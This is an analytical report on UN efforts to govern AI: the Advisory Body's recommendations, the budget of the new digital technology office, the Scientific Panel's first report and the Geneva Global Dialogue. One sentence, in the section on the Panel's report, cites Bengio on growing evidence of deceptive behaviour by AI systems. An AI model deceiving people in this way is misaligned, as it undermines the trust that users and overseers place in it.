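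The United States was content for governments to agree on AI principles at the UN but did not want them to build institutions there. It had led the talks on the Assembly's first resolution on AI, adopted in March 2024, and backed a Chinese one in July after China softened a passage that gave the UN a central role. The US objection to new institutions is fair, since a list of overlapping documents does not prove that UNESCO or ITU cannot do the work. But that is difficult to prove without some body to study the question, and a scientific panel was the cheapest candidate.

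In an interview in late July 2024 for TIME's *Amandeep Singh Gill*, Gill drew on his years in arms control, where diplomats use treaties and confidence-building measures. He thought this toolkit "falls short" for AI because the technology changes too quickly and binding rules are hard to negotiate. He wanted a mix of binding and voluntary norms, but warned that purely voluntary commitments widen the accountability gap. He also said governments would need constant "software reboots" of their understanding, and presented the proposed scientific panel as a way to provide them.

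He thought developers might not admit to a problem in front of officials, for fear of regulation, but might fix it later if they left the room having understood it. For developing countries, he put inclusion in governance first, "so it's not someone deciding" what is good for them, followed by data, computing power and skills. He cited India's Bhashini project, which lets farmers use AI in their own languages.

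He argued that governments had a narrow chance to avoid a cold war over AI. He compared the moment to disarmament talks in London in the mid-1950s. In his telling, the United States and the Soviet Union missed an opportunity there to prevent an arms race and came close to nuclear war a few years later. He took the two Assembly resolutions, which the United States and China had each supported, as a sign that cooperation was still possible. Even with cooperation, he expected the rivalry to continue, balanced by "some bare minimum of collaboration".

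This modest case is easier to defend than talk of a global regulator. The nuclear analogy is its weak part. The Advisory Body itself noted that nuclear weapons, unlike AI, depend on particular materials that are hard to hide. Gill also gave no reason to think that a yearly discussion would restrain two governments that each believed they could win.

### Seven recommendations against the adopted text

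The **scientific panel** would have 30 to 50 unpaid experts, who would publish a yearly survey of AI's capabilities and risks, quarterly digests on uses of AI for development, and extra reports when new dangers appeared. The **policy dialogue** would bring governments, companies and civil society together twice a year to compare rules, discuss the panel's findings and voluntarily report serious AI incidents. Standards bodies would use the **standards exchange** to keep a common register of definitions and look for missing standards, without the UN writing any of its own.

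Three proposals were for countries with few resources. The **capacity development network** would link training centres around the world and share expertise, data and computing power among them. The **global fund** would help pay for this. The **data framework** would set out common principles for the data used to train AI, model contracts, and "data trusts", in which trustees control access to data on behalf of the people who contributed it. The **AI office** would support the other six proposals and advise the Secretary-General.

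| Recommendation | What governments adopted in the Compact | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | A commitment to establish one within the UN, with its terms left to later talks | Kept |
| Policy dialogue | A commitment to start one, with no set frequency and no mention of incident reports | Kept, in looser form |
| Standards exchange | A call for standards bodies to work together | Weakened |
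| Capacity development network | Promises of partnerships and training through existing bodies | Weakened |
| Global fund | A request for voluntary financing options | Postponed |
| Data framework | No framework for AI training data, but a UN working group on data governance in general | Dropped |
| AI office | A request for a proposal on an office for digital coordination, building on the Envoy's | Postponed |

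Governments kept the two proposals that cost little and did not oblige anyone to act on the results, but they changed who was in charge. The members had suggested that the Secretary-General review the panel's mandate after three to five years. ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity* reproduces the Compact's AI passages, in which governments committed to a panel with "balanced geographic representation" and reserved its terms of reference for the General Assembly. The Assembly adopted those terms in August 2025, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025).

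The proposal for a fund shrank during drafting. It was already in the Compact's zero draft of April 2024, and ICT4Peace (2024), a foundation in Geneva, listed a "Global Fund for AI and Emerging Technologies" among that draft's main deliverables. Governments were interested but asked what it would add and what it would cost, according to Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact*. Lynch reported that the Advisory Body's members, in their own drafts, first proposed $1 billion to start the fund and then cut the figure to $100 million. By July the co-facilitators had replaced the fund in the Compact with a request that Guterres suggest ways of raising money, and governments adopted roughly that in September.

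In their final report, the members did not say how large the fund should be, but they estimated that building AI capacity would take $350 million to $1 billion a year, including donated services. They noted that the UN's Joint SDG Fund, which pays for development projects of every kind, raised $57.7 million in 2023. Companies had given it $83,155 in total since 2017. The low end of the members' estimate was about six times what this well-established fund could collect in a year, and donors were unlikely to give $1 billion. The members also knew of a company in a developing country that had spent $70 million on a single three-month training run for a large language model, so a fund of $100 million would have paid for one such run and part of another. They had more modest uses in mind, such as small models that advise farmers in their own language, but $100 million could still do little about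 the divide the fund was meant to narrow.

### Did Gill circulate the draft to sway the talks?

In July 2024, two months before publication, a draft summary of the final report was circulating among diplomats. An observer whom Lynch did not name said Gill had given it to key players in the hope of swaying the talks on the Compact.

The motive is the best-documented part, because the UN announced it from the start. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Launches Advisory Board to Support AI Governance* reported at the launch that the body's recommendations would "feed into negotiations" on the Compact, and the UN's project document made the Envoy's office responsible for linking the two. The timetable also made an early draft almost unavoidable. The members published their final report three days before governments adopted the Compact, too late to change its text. Yet the Compact refers to the body's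 recommendation of a global fund, so negotiators must have known of it before the report was published.

The only evidence of Gill's personal involvement is the one anonymous source. His involvement is plausible, since his office cleared the body's communications, but a co-chair or another member could also have sent out the draft. Showing a draft to the governments it was meant to advise was not improper. But those governments could have been troubled that Gill's office was advising on the Compact while supporting a supposedly independent group with proposals for the same text.

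The July draft cannot have introduced the main ideas to the negotiations. The scientific panel, the fund and a digital technology function in the UN Secretariat were all in the Compact's zero draft three months earlier, according to CADE's *Zero Draft for the Global Digital Compact made available*. The members' interim report of December 2023, which called for an IPCC-like assessment, is more likely to have influenced the panel proposal. Because the Envoy's office worked on both the Compact and the body's reports, outsiders cannot tell whether the other ideas passed from the reports to the Compact or the other way round. Gill may have hoped that the July draft would save the fund and secure the AI office, but it did not save the fund, and the office was secured only later.

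## The permanent office, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

In the Compact, governments asked Guterres to propose an office that would take over the Envoy's staff and help coordinate the UN's digital work. They wanted details of its location, staffing, cost and "mandate renewal", according to the United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 10*. Guterres sent the Assembly his plan in November 2024. Governments approved a cheaper version on 24 December, and the new office, ODET, opened on 1 January 2025. Gill stayed in charge with a new title, Special Envoy for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

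### The money and the posts

Guterres had asked for $2.69 million for 2025 and 16 posts. Ten were new, and six were existing jobs in the Envoy's office that would move from donor funding to the regular budget. The plan went first to the Assembly's budget advisers, the Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions. In *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024), the committee opposed all ten new posts. It thought the six existing jobs would be enough to start with, and it wanted a full map of the UN's coordination bodies so that ODET would not duplicate them.

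Governments followed this guidance, as CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established* noted. The UN General Assembly's draft resolution *Special subjects relating to the proposed programme budget for 2025* (2024) gave ODET $1.54 million and the six converted posts, including Gill's.

ODET therefore got 57% of what Guterres had requested. Governments approved about 55% of his request for the Pact and the Compact together, so ODET was not obviously singled out. But they gave the UN's political affairs department seven new posts and ODET none.

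The new funding was roughly equal to the voluntary contributions it replaced. Between January 2021 and November 2024, the Envoy's office received $5.27 million in such contributions, or about $1.35 million a year. The European Union gave about a third of the total, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, gave $1.5 million. Gill mainly gained more secure funding, because a government that dislikes ODET has to persuade the rest of the Assembly to cut it.

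ODET still planned to look for donors on top of this, and Guterres requested additional resources for it in the proposed UN budget for 2026. But the Assembly approved a budget that largely followed his later plan to cut spending by 15% and posts by almost 19% across the Secretariat, according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 billion budget for 2026 reflects deep cuts*.

### Was another office needed?

UN ODET's *Who we are* lists five tasks. Four carry over from the Envoy's job, and the other is to support the follow-up to the Compact. UN ODET's launch announcement, *A new UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* (2025), described the office's mandate as "strengthened". The office did have stronger standing, but Gill still could not give orders to ITU or UNESCO.

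The first argument against the office is that its coordinating role overlaps with the work of older bodies. The Secretariat told the budget advisers that a dozen UN and related bodies, including ITU and UNESCO, already worked on digital cooperation. It also listed five existing coordination groups. One of them, the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, gets its staff support from ITU and UNESCO.

The Secretariat replied that none of these groups could coordinate across every sector or represent the UN on the Compact as a whole. It promised "horizontal facilitation and not hierarchical oversight", and said small delegations would benefit from having one office to contact first. That is a good point, since a country with a handful of diplomats cannot follow a dozen agencies. The Secretariat's claim that ODET would be an "honest broker" between the agencies is harder to accept, because ODET, like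 them, seeks money and attention for its own work.

Mission creep is a separate worry, because the UN has no single definition of "emerging technologies" and governments had asked for flexible wording so that the office could keep up with events. Guterres also proposed no end date, and described the work on new technologies as "an ongoing function". The lack of an end date was one of the main complaints in *Digital Governance Needs the IGF* (Komaitis, 2024), published eight days before the vote. Komaitis questioned why, if the office existed to carry out the Compact, it should outlive the Compact.

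Komaitis, who had also signed the July 2024 open letter, thought Guterres was reviving the rejected Digital Cooperation Forum under another name. He put the cost at $6 million to $10 million over 2025 and 2026, and argued that the money should go to the Internet Governance Forum, which had broad support and needed funds. He also asked who would have the authority to "pull the plug" if the office failed.

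Once ODET was on the regular budget, governments could shrink it every year, and they started by refusing ten posts. They had no comparable control over an office funded by donations. Komaitis's cost estimate was also well above the final amount, although its lower end matches the two-year total that Guterres had requested. Closing ODET would not by itself have paid for the IGF, because the Assembly would have had to vote that money separately. His point about permanence still holds, because when governments asked for details of mandate renewal, Guterres replied, in effect, that the office would continue.

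Gill's post became permanent, but governments had their own reasons for wanting the office. Its permanence therefore doesn't prove the anonymous 2024 jibe about his job-hunting, which was a guess about his motives.

### What the two AI bodies may do

Governments negotiated the terms of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in New York over several months, CADE reported, and adopted them without a vote on 26 August 2025 as UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

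The Scientific Panel consists of 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year they write one summary of existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and can add shorter briefs on particular subjects. The summary must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the experts can tell governments that a safeguard fails, but not which law to pass. They have no right to inspect a company's models or demand its data, so they depend on what others publish or choose to tell them.

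The Panel's membership rules are stricter than those for the Advisory Body. Candidates apply through an open call and disclose conflicts of interest. The Secretary-General recommends a list, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, and UN employees cannot serve, which rules out a repeat of Gill's double role on the Advisory Body.

The Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups, held over up to two days alongside another UN event. Participants compare policies and discuss the Scientific Panel's findings. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, then write a summary. Participants do not vote on rules, and governments take on no obligations by attending.

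Governments also kept both bodies away from military AI, the subject on which Gill had the most experience. The second revision of the United Nations' draft *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) mentioned the non-military limit only in describing the Compact. By the fourth revision, of 17 July, the limit applied to all the activities of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.

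Governments did not give ODET control of the Scientific Panel or the Global Dialogue, and the resolution does not mention the office. They asked the Secretary-General to arrange support for both bodies "within existing resources and mandates", drawing on the whole UN system, including the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI. A joint secretariat handled the Geneva meeting, according to the United Nations page for the event. ODET's claim to a role is based on its task of supporting the Compact, which includes the decisions on AI. It can help the experts and the co-chairs, but the experts decide what goes into the assessment and the co-chairs decide what goes into the summary.

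### The Scientific Panel's first report

The Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel's 40 experts in February 2026. The United States and Paraguay voted against, according to *UN tech envoy talks AI governance and the private sector* (Cheney, 2026), a Devex interview with Gill. Less than six months earlier, the United States had let the resolution creating the panel pass without a vote. Cheney described the Trump administration as openly sceptical of multilateral rule-setting and in favour of market-led approaches to AI. That is an odd objection to the panel, because its experts cannot set rules. It makes more sense as an objection to what governments might later build on their findings.

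Gill told Cheney that the UN had moved to "a member state-owned approach to AI governance". That accurately describes the change since the Advisory Body, which Guterres himself created. Gill also pointed out that the Scientific Panel's members came in roughly equal numbers from richer and poorer countries.

The experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI elected Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, as co-chairs. The panel published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, after about three months of work. The report covers seven areas: the science of AI, uses in fields such as health and farming, the economy, security and the environment, human rights and democracy, individual and cultural life (including children's safety), and the management of AI systems. Its central warning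 is that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth in what AI can do.

The experts also said that governments need evidence to regulate AI well, but that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to use it. The Scientific Panel has the same difficulty, because a body that summarises existing research once a year will usually be behind a technology that changes every few months. The shorter briefs could help if the panel's 40 members, who have other jobs, can produce them quickly.

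In the press release, Bengio said there was growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI and that science could not guarantee that more capable systems would not cause catastrophic harm, either on their own or through malicious users. Ressa was equally worried about who controls AI, saying the forces pushing it forward "are not the forces that will deliver its benefits". Both statements, reported in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), go about as far as a non-prescriptive body can. Guterres went further and urged leaders to act on the report "without delay". This arrangement seems sensible, since it lets the experts stay neutral while a politician presses for action. But a government that dislikes the conclusions can still treat the panel and Guterres as part of the same campaign.

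### The Geneva meeting

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, next to ITU's annual AI for Good summit. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states took part, three legal scholars wrote in EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*. The co-chairs were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar. (López had chaired the Assembly's budget committee when it turned down ODET's ten posts, as a United Nations press release shows.)

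Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) gives the impression that the meeting adopted a common position, which it had no power to do. Many speakers called for an inclusive, beneficial system, but the formal product was the co-chairs' summary. A central theme of the summary was interoperability, meaning that one country's rules can work alongside another's so that developers do not face contradictory demands.

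Guterres made the announcements in Geneva. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists a child safety pledge, an initiative on AI's environmental transparency, a training network and a Global Fund for AI. The network is the most advanced, with centres nominated in more than twenty countries. The proposed fund is $3 billion, thirty times the last figure in the Advisory Body's drafts. Governments put off even the smaller fund, so proposing a larger one is not in itself progress.

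An EJIL: Talk! comparison of states' written statements found that they differed in whether they mentioned human rights. Those of the European Union, Australia and Uruguay referred explicitly to AI "grounded in international human rights law". The statement of the Group of 77 and China did not contain the words "human rights", "dignity" or "freedom". The statements of Türkiye, Japan and a group of countries promoting cooperation on AI training did not refer to human rights either.

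The scholars conclude that a rights-based approach divides countries. That is probably right, but leaving human rights out of a short speech is weak evidence of opposition. All these governments had accepted human rights as a topic of the Global Dialogue in resolution 79/325. Japan's place on the list also doesn't fit a simple division between Western and other countries. Uruguay is the most telling case because its diplomat delivered the bloc's statement, which didn't mention human rights, while Uruguay's own statement did. A bloc that large can only say what its members agree on, so they may disagree a good deal about what its statement leaves out.

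The scholars thought access to technology was the only theme on which governments could make real commitments. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the head of ITU, said in Geneva that 2.2 billion people had never used the internet. Almost nobody opposes giving them access, but it is harder to settle what they should have access to. Uruguay's representative, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said the next divide would be about "access to the capacity to shape technology". A country that wants to shape AI needs its own computing power, data and engineers, and a say over standards. Companies and governments that lead in AI can offer cheap chatbots to the whole world without giving up any of these.

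### Does talking count as governance?

In Geneva, Gill told UNTV's *GENEVA / AI GOVERNANCE INTERVIEWS* (2026) that the UN was "the most inclusive platform on the globe" for discussing AI and already had a "bedrock of norms", on human rights, development and the environment, on which to base the rules. Otherwise, he warned, power and wealth would collect "in a few zip codes". His claim about inclusiveness is plainly true, but the one about norms is weaker, because governments in Geneva could not even agree on how prominent one of those norms should be.

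Gill had been more modest in February, when he admitted to Cheney that dozens of parallel forums had fragmented the field. He wanted to learn from companies how they governed AI day to day, because national laws were sometimes missing. He also argued that governance could speed up useful applications as well as restrain harmful ones.

Supporters can argue that this work counts as governance because rules usually begin with governments finding out what others are doing and learning to describe a problem in the same terms. The scholars at EJIL: Talk! see the Global Dialogue as a place to compare and contest the approaches of bodies such as the G7 and the OECD, and to make them compatible where appropriate. Countries outside those groups have no other standing invitation to such discussions. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, adds that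 countries have changed their behaviour under non-binding scrutiny before, including the UN's regular reviews of each state's human rights record and the International Monetary Fund's yearly checks on its members' economies. These examples are real, although Schoemaker works at the United Nations University and is not a neutral observer.

Sceptics can answer that governing means changing what someone does, and that participants left Geneva with no obligations. A government could praise safety at the meeting and drop its safety rules soon afterwards. The scholars concede that "dialogues are not concurrent monologues", and much of a UN meeting consists of prepared statements. Schoemaker's examples also support the sceptics' case, because in each of them reviewers examine a particular country and publish their findings. The Global Dialogue has no such procedure, and Schoemaker proposes that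 the UN add peer review.

The sceptics are right about the Global Dialogue as it now stands, which is better described as preparation for governance. It could become more than that if governments agreed to report on their own policies and let others question them. This would not require a treaty, but the large AI powers would have to take part.

The United States and China each lead AI groups outside the UN. The United States leads Pax Silica, which coordinates the supply of materials and computing resources for AI among chosen partners. China led the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026, with 29 members. Schoemaker stresses that this organisation is for cooperation and does not make rules. Washington voted against the Scientific Panel's members, while Beijing joined the Group of 77 in calling for wider access to technology in the same month that it set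 up its own organisation. China can use the UN to win support from developing countries and still keep practical cooperation in an organisation it leads. Schoemaker worries that all such groups choose their own members, and that a poor country may get computing power from them only on terms it had no part in setting, which he calls "dependency with better access".

### The decisions due in 2027

Guterres leaves after ten years as Secretary-General. His successor takes office on 1 January 2027 and inherits the fund, the pledge and the training network, none of which the Assembly has to pay for.

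The second Global Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027, when the Scientific Panel will present its next report. Unlike the first Dialogue's co-chairs, those of the second must consult governments and try to reach "common understandings" on the priorities for governing AI internationally. These would not be binding either, but governments would have to negotiate them, so for the first time the Dialogue could visibly fail to reach agreement.

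Those understandings will feed into the review of the Compact at the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, where governments can also decide whether to continue the terms of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Schoemaker thinks the scope of the review matters most. Governments could check the Compact's paragraphs one by one, or they could examine how all the separate arrangements on AI, including the American and Chinese ones, affect the countries outside them. The wider review would be more useful, but the United States and China both have reasons to prefer the narrow one.

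The UN has not announced whether Gill will stay. His official biography, UN ODET's *Leadership*, gives no end date for his appointment. The Assembly made the post permanent, but the next Secretary-General can appoint someone else.
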